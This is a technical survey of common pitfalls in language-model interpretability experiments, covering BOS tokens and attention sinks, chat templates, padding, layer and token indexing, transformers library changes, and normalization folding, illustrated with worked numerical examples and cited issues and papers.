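Whether a text should begin with BOS depends on how the developers trained the model, and the tokenizer's default isn't always reliable. In *Tokenizer needs to be fixed for BOS handling*, dzhulgakov reported that a Llama 3.2 tokenizer's plain encode call left BOS out. TransformerLens adds BOS by default, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. According to the source file, users should turn this setting off when they tokenize a fragment of a longer prompt, and most off-by-one position errors come from it. Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens issues and pull requests* lists proposals to turn it off by default for the Bloom and Qwen families, which would make an old script produce different tokens from the same text.

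A prompt usually ends up with two BOS tokens because two parts of the software each add one. In Gya123's case, the chat template added one and the tokenizer added another. Raschka's *why prompt templates matter* explains that this can happen when a script turns the template into text and then tokenizes the text in a separate call. The decoded prompt looks almost identical to the correct one, but the model may behave differently. A script can avoid the problem by doing both steps in one call or by disabling special tokens in the tokenizer call.

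### Why the first token matters so much

A missing beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token can do much more damage than most single-token errors. An attention head's weights over the tokens it can attend to always add up to 1, even when none of those tokens has information useful to the head. In training, many heads learn to put their weight in such cases on the first token, which every later token can attend to. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

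The sink's activations are also abnormal. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a very small number of activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, these occur in two fixed entries of the vector, at the starting token and at the first full stop or newline. Their values stay largely constant regardless of the text.

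Such large values hide information about the word itself. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), normalization turns these tokens into nearly constant vectors and largely erases the differences between them. Suppose a residual stream has 768 entries, each about 3 in size, and normalization rescales every vector to an average entry size of 1. An ordinary token's entries all become about 1 in size. If one entry is 3,000 instead, it becomes 27.7 and the others shrink to 0.03. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.999 even if they share only the large entry. If a film review begins with "Terrible" and the script omits the BOS token, a researcher who reads the residual stream at that position may find almost no trace of the word. ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model, fails on subjects in the first position for a related reason.

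*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) tested models of 120 million parameters with and without BOS. When training texts always began with BOS, removing it at test time cut the sink metric, which measures how much heads concentrate on the first token, from 90.84% to 0.05%. Loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. Models trained without BOS formed a slightly weaker sink on whatever token came first.

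Larger released models differ in which token is distorted when BOS is omitted. *House of Cards* (2024) found that without BOS, Mistral-7B has its massive activations at the first full stop, and the opening word is unaffected. Adding BOS at the start moves them to the BOS token. Llama-2 has them at the starting position whether or not BOS is there. Omitting BOS therefore distorts the first word in Llama-2 and the first full stop in Mistral-7B, so a researcher who has checked one model can't assume the same of the other.

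Newer designs still have the problem. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes first-token activations that reach hundreds or thousands of times those of other tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in a model with a separate, learnable sink, several heads still attended substantially to the first token.

### Effects on sparse autoencoders

Squared-error metrics weight long vectors heavily, so a few BOS tokens could make Kissane and colleagues' transferred SAE look broken. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single vector 30 times as long as each of the others accounts for 47% of the total squared length.

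Normalized error, the usual metric, can also be misleading. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that first-position vectors are generally more than ten times as long as the rest, and that SAEs reconstructed them unusually well by this metric. Yet replacing the real vectors with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions significantly more at the first position than at others, probably because later tokens depend on the sink, so a small relative error in it affects all of them.

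Lieberum and colleagues excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens when training the Gemma Scope SAEs, and left special tokens out of their metrics, to keep these outliers out. This works as long as the outlier is a special token. If a user forgets BOS and an ordinary word becomes the sink, a filter for special tokens won't remove it, and the SAE has to process a kind of vector that was rare or absent in its training data.

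Including BOS in a later analysis causes a different problem. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, shows a Gemma Scope latent that GPT-4o-mini labelled as instances of the BOS token. That SAE was never trained on BOS activations, so the latent cannot have formed to represent them. It may activate on BOS mainly because the BOS activation vector is so long.

A standard SAE's design makes this likely. It scores a latent by the inner product of the latent's direction $w$ and the activation $x$:

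$$\langle w, x \rangle = \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert x \rVert \cos(w, x)$$

The score is an inner product, so doubling the length of $x$ doubles the score even if the direction of $x$ stays the same. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found that this affects many tokens besides BOS. They trained a standard SAE on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B. Its variance explained, where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 overall but −184 for the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors, whose reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the originals. When they replaced the inner product with a score based mostly on direction, variance explained hardly changed overall but became positive for the longest vectors. The accuracy of the best single latent at identifying a labelled concept also rose from 0.667 to 0.813. Masking BOS is therefore worthwhile but doesn't deal with every long vector.

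### Chat templates

Each chat model learned from conversations in a particular format. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows that Mistral and Zephyr mark the user's turn with different tokens, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. If a dataset already stores its conversations in the model's format, a researcher can easily apply the chat template a second time by mistake, which puts the original markers inside the user's message.

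A good score doesn't prove that the format was right. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions each, with and without the chat template, and all six scored lower with it. The project also found that earlier code for the same kind of experiment applied the template to its Qwen models but not to LLaMA-3.2-3B, so comparing LLaMA with the Qwen models would mix a difference in format with a difference in ability.

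Omitting the template also changes the activations. *As a Language Model* (2026) studied how eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models talk about themselves. For each pair, it drew a line from the base model's activations to the tuned model's activations with the template. Without the template, the tuned model's activations lay on average 38% of the way along that line. A researcher who forgets the template would still find the expected difference from the base model but would probably underestimate it.

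Templates also change the position of the token a researcher wants to read. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour. They often extract it from the template tokens between the user's message and the reply. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that the number of template tokens differs between models, which can change the best position to read. For example, the third token from the end may be a line break in one model and a role marker in another.

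In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing program, turning on the chat template also removes the space before the answer, according to its guide, *Chat Templates*. This is deliberate and prevents clashes with the template, but comparing scores with the option on and off therefore tests two changes at once.

### Padding

Programs usually run texts in batches, and all the texts in a batch must have the same length. Shorter ones get padding tokens, on the right or the left. An attention mask tells the model which tokens to ignore, and position numbers tell it where each token stands. For a three-token text in a five-token batch, the possibilities look like this:

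| Padding | Tokens | Mask | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | a, b, c, pad, pad | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 1 2 3 4 |
| Left, correct | pad, pad, a, b, c | 0 0 1 1 1 | –, –, 0 1 2 |
| Left, wrong positions | pad, pad, a, b, c | 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 1 2 3 4 |

With right padding, the real tokens come first and can't attend to the padding after them, so their activations are correct. But a script that reads the last position in each row may get a padding token instead of the last real token. Suppose the sentiment study of 1,000 film reviews uses right padding and copies the final column of each batch. For every review shorter than the longest in its batch, the script saves the activation of a padding token. That token can still attend to the review before it, so its activation may contain some information about sentiment. The probe could then score well above chance, and the researcher would have little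 reason to suspect an error.

Text generation needs left padding because it puts the last real token in the final column. Left padding requires a correct mask, to keep real tokens from attending to the padding, and corrected positions. In *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi supplied the mask but not the positions. Without padding, GPT-2 continued "Hello, my dog is cute" with "I'm not sure if she's a puppy." With four padding tokens on the left, it repeated "hello" ten times.

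*Batch generation with GPT2* describes a fix that calculates the positions from the mask $m$:

$$p_t = \left(\sum_{s \le t} m_s\right) - 1$$

The mask 0 0 1 1 1 then gives the real tokens positions 0, 1 and 2. But the fix is in the library's text-generation routine. Interpretability scripts often call the model directly to read its activations, so they may bypass the fix. They also print no text that might reveal the mistake.

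Models with rotary position embeddings should be less sensitive to shifted positions, because a constant shift leaves the distances between tokens unchanged. But a user in *Different model.generate() predictions between batched and unbatched/padded token inputs* saw drastically different predictions for padded prompts in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, which use rotary embeddings, as well as in OPT models. Shifted positions can't easily explain all of those cases, but padding on the wrong side might.

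Defaults for the padding side have been inconsistent. In *padding_side discrepancy*, Muennighoff found that two BLOOM tokenizers padded on opposite sides when they should have matched. According to a pull request in the Ecosyste.ms list, TransformerLens always defaulted to right padding unless the user explicitly set the side. Hugging Face's text-generation pipeline now automatically selects left padding for decoder-only models, according to transformers' *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*.

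A fix in one library may not reach the tools built on it. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, louislichen applied a proposed TransformerLens fix for left padding, and Llama 3.1 8B then gave matching results for batched and single prompts. The mismatch came back in circuit-tracer, a library that replaces parts of a model with more interpretable ones.

The obvious check is to run each text alone and again in a padded batch, using more than one padding length, and compare the real tokens. In *Bug Report*, atbolsh tried 13 lengths on an image prompt for Gemma 4 12B. Twelve changed the logits by less than 1, but the remaining length changed them by up to 40 and made an audio marker the top prediction. The bug, which Google reproduced, appeared only when the padded length was one more than a multiple of 32, and it did not affect text-only prompts.

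Small mismatches can have a harmless cause. In *Why do the value of logits change*, a discussion nnethercott started, another user found that Llama 3's logits depended on the batch size in bf16, but the difference disappeared in fp32. Batched comparisons therefore need fp32 for the same reason parity tests do.

### Answers longer than one token

Researchers often measure what a model "knows" by the probability it gives to an answer. If the answer has several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. A script that looks up only the first token measures the probability that the output starts with that token, rather than the probability of the whole answer.

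Suppose the prompt is "After missing the train she felt". The tokenizer splits " unhappy" into " un" and "happy", and " unlucky" into " un" and "lucky". The model assigns a probability of 0.30 to " un" and, after " un", 0.10 to "happy" and 0.60 to "lucky". A third candidate, " tired", is a single token with a probability of 0.20.

| Candidate | First piece only | All pieces |
|---|---|---|
| unhappy | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
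| unlucky | 0.30 | 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 |
| tired | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first-piece score is higher for " unhappy" than for " tired", although " tired" is almost seven times as probable. The score is also the same for " unhappy" and " unlucky", because both begin with " un". If a researcher uses activation patching to find what makes " unlucky" more probable than " unhappy", the script subtracts a number from itself, so the measured difference is exactly zero for every component and no part of the network appears to matter.

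Even the full product can overstate the probability of a word, because tokens in GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The 0.03 for " unhappy" includes texts in which the word continues, as in "unhappy-looking". *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) proves that word probabilities computed this way can add up to more than 1. For example, if a model gives a token a probability of 1, and then gives a probability of 1 to a token that continues the same word, the short word and the long word both get a probability of 1.

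Pimentel and Meister (2024) derive the correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. It multiplies the product by the probability that a new word begins after these pieces, and divides by the probability that one began before them. If those probabilities are 0.80 and 0.96, the computed probability of " unhappy" falls from 0.03 to 0.025. They found the error in many recent linguistic studies and repeated two earlier analyses with the correction. The measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held.

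The correction is meant for whole words. For other spans of text, *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) recommends first converting the model's token probabilities into probabilities over characters. Many interpretability experiments can avoid the problem by tokenizing each candidate answer with its leading space and using only answers that are single, distinct tokens.

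## Are activations read from the right layer and token position?

For a 20-token film review, GPT-2 small can return 13 vectors at each token position, or 260 in total. Every vector has 768 entries, so a script that copies the wrong one gets no error message. The script selects a vector by a layer index and a position index, and people count both layers and positions in more than one way.

### Thirteen states from twelve layers

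A model in Hugging Face's transformers library can return its hidden states as a tuple, `hidden_states`. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* defines it as one entry for the embeddings plus one for the output of each layer, so a 12-layer model returns 13 entries. Python counts from 0, so entry 0 is the embedding, the vector each token has before any layer has run. Most code calls the first layer block 0, so the output of block $i$ is entry $i+1$. TransformerLens uses this rule to match its own hooks to Hugging Face's entries.

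| Vector in a 12-layer model | Entry in hidden_states | Block number, from 0 | Block number, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | – | – |
| Output of the first block | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of the eighth block | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Output of the ninth block | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Output of the last block | 12 | 11 | 12 |

"Layer 8" can mean hidden_states[8] or hidden_states[9], depending on the paper. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) drops hidden_states[0] and numbers the remaining entries from 0, so its layer 8 is hidden_states[9], as an appendix explains. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) is even clearer because it gives both numbers. It reads the output of block 19, counted from 0, which is hidden_states[20]. The paper chose that block as 0.7 of the way through a 28-block Qwen model. Since 0.7 × 28 is 19.6, a reader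 told only "70% depth" could round to 19 or 20, and could then apply either number to the blocks or to the entries of hidden_states.

The extra entry also removes a useful error message. Trying to read block 12 from a list of 12 blocks numbered from 0 raises an error, but hidden_states[12] exists. A loop over entries 0 to 11 also runs without an error. It never reads the last block's output and labels the embedding "layer 0", so a property that first appears in the output of block 7 shows up at layer 8 on the plot.

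Entry 0 is easy to recognize in a model with rotary embeddings, such as Llama, because a token has the same embedding in every text. If all 1,000 reviews end in a full stop, the last token's embedding is identical in all of them, and a probe trained on it can't beat chance.

### A vector found at one layer and used at the next

A probe trained on the wrong entry adjusts to it, so often only the layer named in the paper is wrong. A vector carried over from another script can't adjust. Say a researcher finds a sentiment direction $v$ in hidden_states[8] and calls it a layer 8 direction. A colleague reads "layer 8" as block 8 and adds $v$ to that block's output, which is entry 9. Write $h_8$ for the stream entering block 8 and $F_8(h)$ for everything the block adds to it. The researcher meant the stream after block 8 to be

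$$h_8 + v + F_8(h_8 + v)$$

but the colleague's script produces

$$h_8 + v + F_8(h_8)$$

The two differ by $F_8(h_8+v) - F_8(h_8)$, which is block 8's response to the vector. The colleague's version lacks this term because it adds $v$ after block 8 has run. The later blocks still receive $v$, so the steering will probably have some effect.

Being off by one layer can matter a good deal. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the vectors at layers 23 and 24 performed worse than those at neighbouring layers. To find out why, the paper trained more vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. A vector inserted just after the normalization at the start of layer 25 largely recovered the lost performance, so that normalization was limiting vectors added before it. Each of these vectors was trained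 for the place where it was used. A vector added at layer 24 by mistake would be limited by the same normalization and would also have been trained for a different layer.

With a probe, the damage can depend on the metric. A probe computes $w \cdot x + b$ and classifies the text as positive if the result is above 0. Suppose positive reviews score about +1 on entry 8 and negative ones about −1, and block 8 adds 3 to every score. On entry 9 the scores are about 4 and 2, so the probe classifies every review as positive and its accuracy falls to 50%. But positive reviews still score higher than negative ones, so the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, doesn't change. The mistake would not show up in a paper that reports only AUROC.

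### Normalizing the last state twice

The last entry of the tuple is often a different kind of vector from the others. Hugging Face warns that some models normalize the last hidden state, or process it in some other way, before returning it. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which checked the library's source code in version 5.19.0, Llama and Qwen2 are among them. In such a model with $L$ layers, entries 1 to $L-1$ are the raw residual stream, and entry $L$ has already been through the final normalization. You can't tell from the general definition of hidden_states whether other models do the same. In *Last layer hidden state*, a user asked whether the last of GPT-2's 13 states came from before or after the final normalization.

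The logit lens is where this causes trouble, because it applies the final normalization and then the output matrix to whatever vector it is given. That is correct for every raw entry, but it normalizes Llama's last entry a second time. Llama uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$:

$$\text{norm}(x) = \frac{\gamma \odot x}{\text{rms}(x)}$$

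The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Applying the formula to its own output gives

$$\text{norm}(\text{norm}(x)) = \frac{\gamma^2 \odot x}{\text{rms}(\gamma \odot x)}$$

The second pass would change nothing if all the gains were equal, but real gains are unequal, and the second pass squares them. For example, with gains of 1 and 3, the vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 3) after one pass and about (0.45, 4.02) after two. If token A's logit is four times the first entry and token B's logit is the second entry, A has the higher logit after one pass (4 versus 3), but B has the higher logit after two (4.0 versus 1.8).

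A logit lens should reproduce the model's own logits at the last layer, and one that normalizes twice won't. A researcher who is following the correct answer from layer to layer may not make that comparison, and will see only a sudden turn at the last point of the curve, which looks like something the model does late in its computation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks for that kind of late change, using the logit lens to find where a model suppresses the correct answer when counting characters. Its code therefore normalizes a state only after checking that it isn't already the output of a normalization layer.

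Whether to normalize a vector before applying the output matrix depends on where the vector came from. An example in the documentation of nnsight, a library for reading and editing a model's internals, takes the output of GPT-2's last block, normalizes it and applies the output matrix. This is correct because a block's output has not been through the final normalization. The same steps would be wrong for the last entry of Llama's hidden_states, which is already normalized. This exception also affects parity tests. TransformerLens' table matches the output of block $i$ with entry $i+1$, even for the last block, so on Llama a correct implementation would seem to fail there.

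*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) studies answers that can be decoded from a model's activations even though the model gets them wrong. Its submitted code made this mistake, normalizing the last state a second time before applying the output matrix. The revised version reports the error in an appendix, along with four other changes. One of these fixed a related mismatch. The interventions had altered the state before normalization, and they now alter the normalized state just before the output matrix is applied. The revision also changed the prompts and the set of questions, so comparing the two versions doesn't show how much the double normalization alone affected the results.

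### When item 0 stopped being the activations

Transformers 4.54 changed the Llama and Qwen layers, and Dumas blames this change for silent bugs in many experiments. It made scripts read the right layer but drop most of the texts. The effects depend on how a script was written. The table shows what happens to a batch of 32 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in a Llama model with vectors of 4,096 numbers. In the table, "output" is what the layer returns and $v$ is a steering vector.

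| Code | Before: a tuple | After: a bare tensor |
|---|---|---|
| output[0] | [32, 20, 4096]: every prompt | [20, 4096]: the first prompt |
| output[0][..., -1, :] | [32, 4096]: the last token of each prompt | [4096]: the last token of the first prompt |
| output[0][:, -1, :] | [32, 4096]: the last token of each prompt | An error, because the tensor has only two dimensions |
| output[0][:] += v | Steers all 32 prompts | Steers the first prompt |
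| output[0][:, 5] = 0 | Erases the vector at position 5 in every prompt | Erases entry 5 of every vector in the first prompt |

The second and third rows do the same thing under the old behaviour, and many programmers would use them interchangeably. After the update, one stops the run and the other continues with 1/32 of the data.

Averaging hides the loss because the mean has 4,096 entries however many token vectors go into it. A common way to find a steering vector is to subtract the mean activation over one set of texts from the mean over another. Each batch contributed 640 token vectors to its mean under the old behaviour, but contributes only 20 under the new one, all from a single prompt. The resulting direction would probably be noisy and would partly reflect the topics of whichever prompts came first in their batches.

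Steering experiments lose most of their effect. If a vector would raise the rate of some behaviour from 10% to 74%, but the script applies it to only one prompt in 32, the measured rate rises by 64/32 = 2 percentage points, to 12%. The researcher may well report that steering barely works on this model. The error in the last row of the table causes a similar false negative. An ablation meant to remove everything at one position instead removes one number in 4,096 from a single prompt, so the position appears not to matter.

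None of this shows up with a batch of one, because output[0] then holds the correct numbers and lacks only the batch dimension. People usually test a script on one prompt before running it on thousands, so the bug can go unnoticed until the full run. Because output[0] selects only the first prompt, a steering effect that shrinks as the batch grows is strong evidence of this bug.

Hugging Face had good reasons for the change. According to the Transformers release notes for 4.54, the files for the standard Llama models were down to 500 lines of code. Each model's code used to collect its own hidden states and attention weights, according to Hugging Face's *Tracing model intermediate outputs*, but the library now attaches hooks that collect them. A layer can therefore return just the updated stream. Users who only want text never see what a layer returns, but interpretability scripts depend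 on it.

The opposite mismatch caused an obvious failure. sbhavani (2026), in *fix(examples): te_llama compatibility with transformers >= 4.57*, repaired an NVIDIA example that replaces Llama's layers with its own. The example stopped working because the replacement still returned a tuple where the surrounding model expected a tensor. sbhavani dates the break to version 4.57 rather than 4.54, so different scripts may have broken at different releases.

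The inconsistency remains. According to nnsight, as of November 2026, a GPT-2 block returns a plain tensor, while some other modules, such as attention, return a tuple and need the [0]. The hidden_states field can also vary. NVIDIA's *model output utils* notes that some custom models save memory by storing only the final state there, as a single tensor. On such a model, hidden_states[8] returns the final state for the ninth text in the batch instead of a layer. NVIDIA supplies a function that handles both forms. Dumas' library has accessors that always return the tensor, and its automatic tests caught the 4.54 change on the day it came out. A script without such a library can check whether it received a tuple, and stop if the activations don't have three dimensions.

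### A difference between models that depended on depth

A script can read the layer its author specified and still give a misleading answer. Reblitz-Richardson compared how Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B refuse requests. The experiment replaced activations to add or remove harmful content in a request, and measured how much each change affected refusal. An asymmetry score was positive if adding harmful content had the larger effect. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo −0.20, a difference of 1.03 before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 1.61. Adding harmful content seemed to make Llama refuse, but removing it did not seem to reverse the refusal.

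Repeating the intervention at other layers suggested that Llama's refusal was already determined before layer 16, so removing the harmful content there came too late. Removing it at layers 8, 12 and 14 reduced Llama's refusal by 0.12, 0.11 and 0.20, but removing it at layer 16 changed refusal by only 0.014. In OLMo, the change at layer 16 was still 0.62. When both models were measured at layer 12, Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo −0.54, and the difference between them shrank from 1.03 to 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson withdrew the claim about a latch.

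This was a choice of depth, not an indexing error. The usual precaution of comparing models at the same relative depth wouldn't have helped, because both have 32 layers and layer 16 is halfway through each. The models differed in how much of the decision each had computed by that layer. Llama's response nearly vanished within two layers, so a small indexing error in this part of the network could also change the result substantially.

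The corrected comparison is less precise than reporting it to two decimals implies. Reblitz-Richardson gives no confidence interval for the 0.26, and Llama's interval at layer 12 runs from −0.47 to +0.03. In two different runs, the measured effect of removing harm from Llama at layer 12 was −0.11 and −0.57, the same direction but very different sizes. Another difference between the models remained at layer 12, where patching only a small set of moral directions reproduced 85% of the full patch's effect on refusal in Llama but 43% in OLMo.

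### Off by one token

Token positions can also be off by one. The activation at one token produces the model's prediction for the next token, so in "The capital of France is Paris", the model predicts " Paris" at the position of " is". A script that reads the position of " Paris" instead gets a residual stream that began as the embedding of " Paris". A probe for the answer will then succeed at every layer, including entry 0, and the researcher may conclude that the model represents the answer from the start.

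It can also be right to read activations at the answer itself. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* tries to judge an answer the model has already given, so for multiple-choice questions it reads the token of the answer letter. For its other task, it averages over every token of the security identifiers in the response. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt and states that its batches are padded on the left, so these are real tokens rather than padding. Another researcher couldn't repeat the measurements without these details, which take only a few words to report.

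### When the sparse autoencoder picks the token

The position can also change without anybody choosing it. To ablate an SAE latent, researchers subtract its contribution from the residual stream at some token and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t - a_f d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the latent's direction and $a_f$ is its strength at token $t$. A latent is active at many tokens, and researchers usually measure it at the token where it is strongest. Because the SAE computes that strength, the same latent can peak at different tokens in two SAEs. Comparing the SAEs at those peaks then mixes differences between the SAEs with differences in the text.

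*Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) tries to separate the two. Noël trained six SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and another six for Gemma 3 1B. All six in a set started from the same random values, so a given latent, such as number 50, began as the same direction in each. They also trained on the same 12 million tokens. They differed in one training choice each, such as a lower learning rate, a different order of the texts, or 41 active latents per token instead of 82.

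Even these closely related SAEs rarely had a latent's strongest activation on the same token. On 384 test sequences, the top token matched between two SAEs for 13.9% of latents in Gemma 2 and 11.3% in Gemma 3. Choosing randomly among the tokens where the latent was active would have produced a match 3.5% of the time in Gemma 2, so agreement was above chance but low. Agreement in Gemma 2 fell from 18.1% with 96 sequences to 10.0% with 1,536, because with more text each latent had more places to peak.

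Noël then measured how much this matters by splitting the variation in the ablation effects into parts. The relevant part is the interaction between latent and SAE, which is large if, for example, one latent matters a lot in the first SAE and little in the second, while another latent does the reverse. A reader would normally take a large interaction to mean that the latents' roles differ between SAEs.

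| Model | Latents | Interaction, each SAE at its own top tokens | Interaction, all SAEs at shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

The percentages are shares of the total variance, and 0.0% means too small to distinguish from zero. Most of the apparent disagreement therefore came from measuring at different tokens. The latent had to be active in all six SAEs at each shared token, and Noël's rule favoured tokens where it was strongly active in all six, which might have made agreement look better than it is. With a less selective rule, the interaction stayed at 0.0% in Gemma 2 but was 6.3% in Gemma 3, so the result is firmer for Gemma 2.

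Twelve million tokens is also very little training. To see whether better SAEs agree more, Noël matched latents with similar directions across six Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained far more heavily. Pairs of SAEs agreed on the top token for 30% to 48% of their matched latents, and for at most about 60% of those with nearly identical directions. Well-trained SAEs therefore have the problem too, though it is milder. Nobody has repeated the variance calculation on them, because it needs SAEs that share a starting point and the released ones don't.

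An earlier version of the paper concluded from the uncontrolled measurements that causal importance isn't a property of a latent at all. Noël withdrew that conclusion because each SAE had been measured at its own top tokens, and only 49 of the 5,436 combinations of latent and position were common to all six SAEs. Reanalysing the old data could not separate the SAE's influence from the token's, so Noël had to run the measurements again. In the old data, the choice of position among a latent's own top tokens accounted for 67.4% of the variance, against 16.9% for the latent itself. Noël could not find what makes one position differ from another. A token's place in the text, the latent's strength there and the rank of that strength together explained only 0.5% of the variation.

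Noël also checked how five published papers that ablate single latents describe their methods. By Noël's count, none reports the position as a condition of the measurement, although one describes ablating at a single hand-picked token. None divides the effect by the size of the change made to the residual stream, as Noël recommends. Skipping this step can reverse a finding. In Noël's comparison, the rarest latents of a trained SAE had about 0.7 times the raw effect of the rarest latents of a random SAE, but about 1.7 times the effect per unit of change.

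The audit covers only what the papers reported, and their authors may have controlled for position without mentioning it. Noël also took measurements at the top token for an earlier draft and didn't report it there, because "it did not look like a choice".

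## Is normalization handled the same way at every step?

Two scripts can read the same layer at the same token and still save different vectors with the same number of dimensions. One may copy the residual stream before a normalization step and the other after it, or one may use a library that moves part of the normalization into the model's weights.

### What the two norms compute

GPT-2 uses LayerNorm. For a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, it computes

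$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and normally has no bias. Its formula is $\gamma \odot x/\text{rms}(x)$, as in the logit lens example.

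Doubling $x$ leaves the output of both formulas almost unchanged, because both divide by the vector's size. Adding 5 to every entry doesn't change LayerNorm's output, but it does change RMSNorm's.

### Folding the gain and bias into the weights

A matrix multiplication usually follows the norm. Write $n$ for the vector after the division but before the gain, $W$ for the next weight matrix and $b$ for its bias. The model computes

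$$(\gamma \odot n + \beta)\,W + b = n\,\big(\text{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + \big(\beta W + b\big)$$

The matrix $\text{diag}(\gamma)W$ is $W$ with each row multiplied by the matching gain. In a process called folding, a library can store $\text{diag}(\gamma)W$ as the new matrix and $\beta W + b$ as the new bias, then drop $\gamma$ and $\beta$ from the norm. Folding gives researchers fewer steps to analyse and leaves the model's predictions the same, but it changes the vector between the norm and the matrix from $\gamma \odot n + \beta$ to $n$.

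Take RMSNorm with gains of 2 and 0.5 and the input (1, 7), whose root mean square is 5.

| | Gain kept in the norm | Gain folded into the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vector after the norm | (0.4, 0.7) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Next weights | (3, 4) | (6, 2) |
| Output | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Score of a probe with weights (5, −2) | +0.6 | −1.8 |

A parity test on the outputs passes, but a probe fitted under one convention gives the opposite answer under the other.

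This kind of folding doesn't affect the residual stream, but centring does. The older loading class in TransformerLens centres the weights that write to the stream, so that everything a layer adds has a mean of zero. LayerNorm would subtract the mean anyway, so GPT-2's predictions don't change. But a residual vector of (5, 1, 3) becomes (2, −2, 0). If an SAE latent scores vectors with the weights (1, 1, 1), its score falls from 9 to 0, while a latent with the weights (1, −1, 0) scores 4 either way. An SAE trained with one convention and used with the other can therefore have some latents that work normally and others that are badly wrong. *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide for the popular SAE training library SAELens, says it is often best to turn centring off.

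Some models allow only part of this preprocessing. Lieberum and colleagues published loading code for Gemma 2 that turns off two kinds of centring. Centring the residual stream is invalid because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean. Centring the output matrix subtracts the same number from every logit, which normally has no effect on the probabilities, but Gemma 2 applies its softcap afterwards, so the subtraction changes the gaps between logits. With a cap of 30, logits of 40 and 20 end up 8.6 apart, but subtracting 30 from both first would leave them 19.3 apart.

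Gemma 2 also normalizes the input and output of every attention block and MLP, but only the gains of the input norms can be folded. The result of an output norm is added directly to the residual stream, so there is no following matrix to absorb the gain. Moving the gain into the preceding matrix would change the vector's size before the norm divides by it.

The MLP SAEs from that project, Gemma Scope, take the MLP's output after the end norm, but a hook on the MLP itself copies the vector before that norm. The project also released transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input and require a model with the start gain folded. TransformerLens 3 keeps the original weights by default, so its vectors after the norm still include the gain and are wrong for a transcoder. The length of the input vectors is a quick check. With the gain folded, RMSNorm gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$,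 which is 48 for the 2,304 entries of Gemma 2 2B. If the lengths vary from token to token, the vectors probably still include the gain.

### The division that cannot be folded

The gain and bias are fixed numbers, but the divisor depends on the text. Many researchers treat it as fixed anyway when they use direct logit attribution to estimate how much each attention head adds to a logit. They save the divisor from the full run, divide the head's output by it and multiply by the output matrix.

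Direct logit attribution can miss an effect entirely. Suppose the final residual vector is (1, 7), a head contributed (0, 6) of it, and the logit is the first entry after RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1. Direct logit attribution assigns the head a contribution of 0 because the head added nothing to the first entry. But the vector's RMS is 5 with the head and 1 without it, so the logit is 1/5 = 0.2 with the head and 1/1 = 1 without it. The head lowered the logit by 0.8 by making the vector longer.

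*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in GPT-2 small by comparing the estimate with the effect of subtracting each head's output before the final norm. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effects (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The error was exactly zero in a copy of the model fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. With ordinary fine-tuning it was still 58%, so the improvement came from removing the norm.

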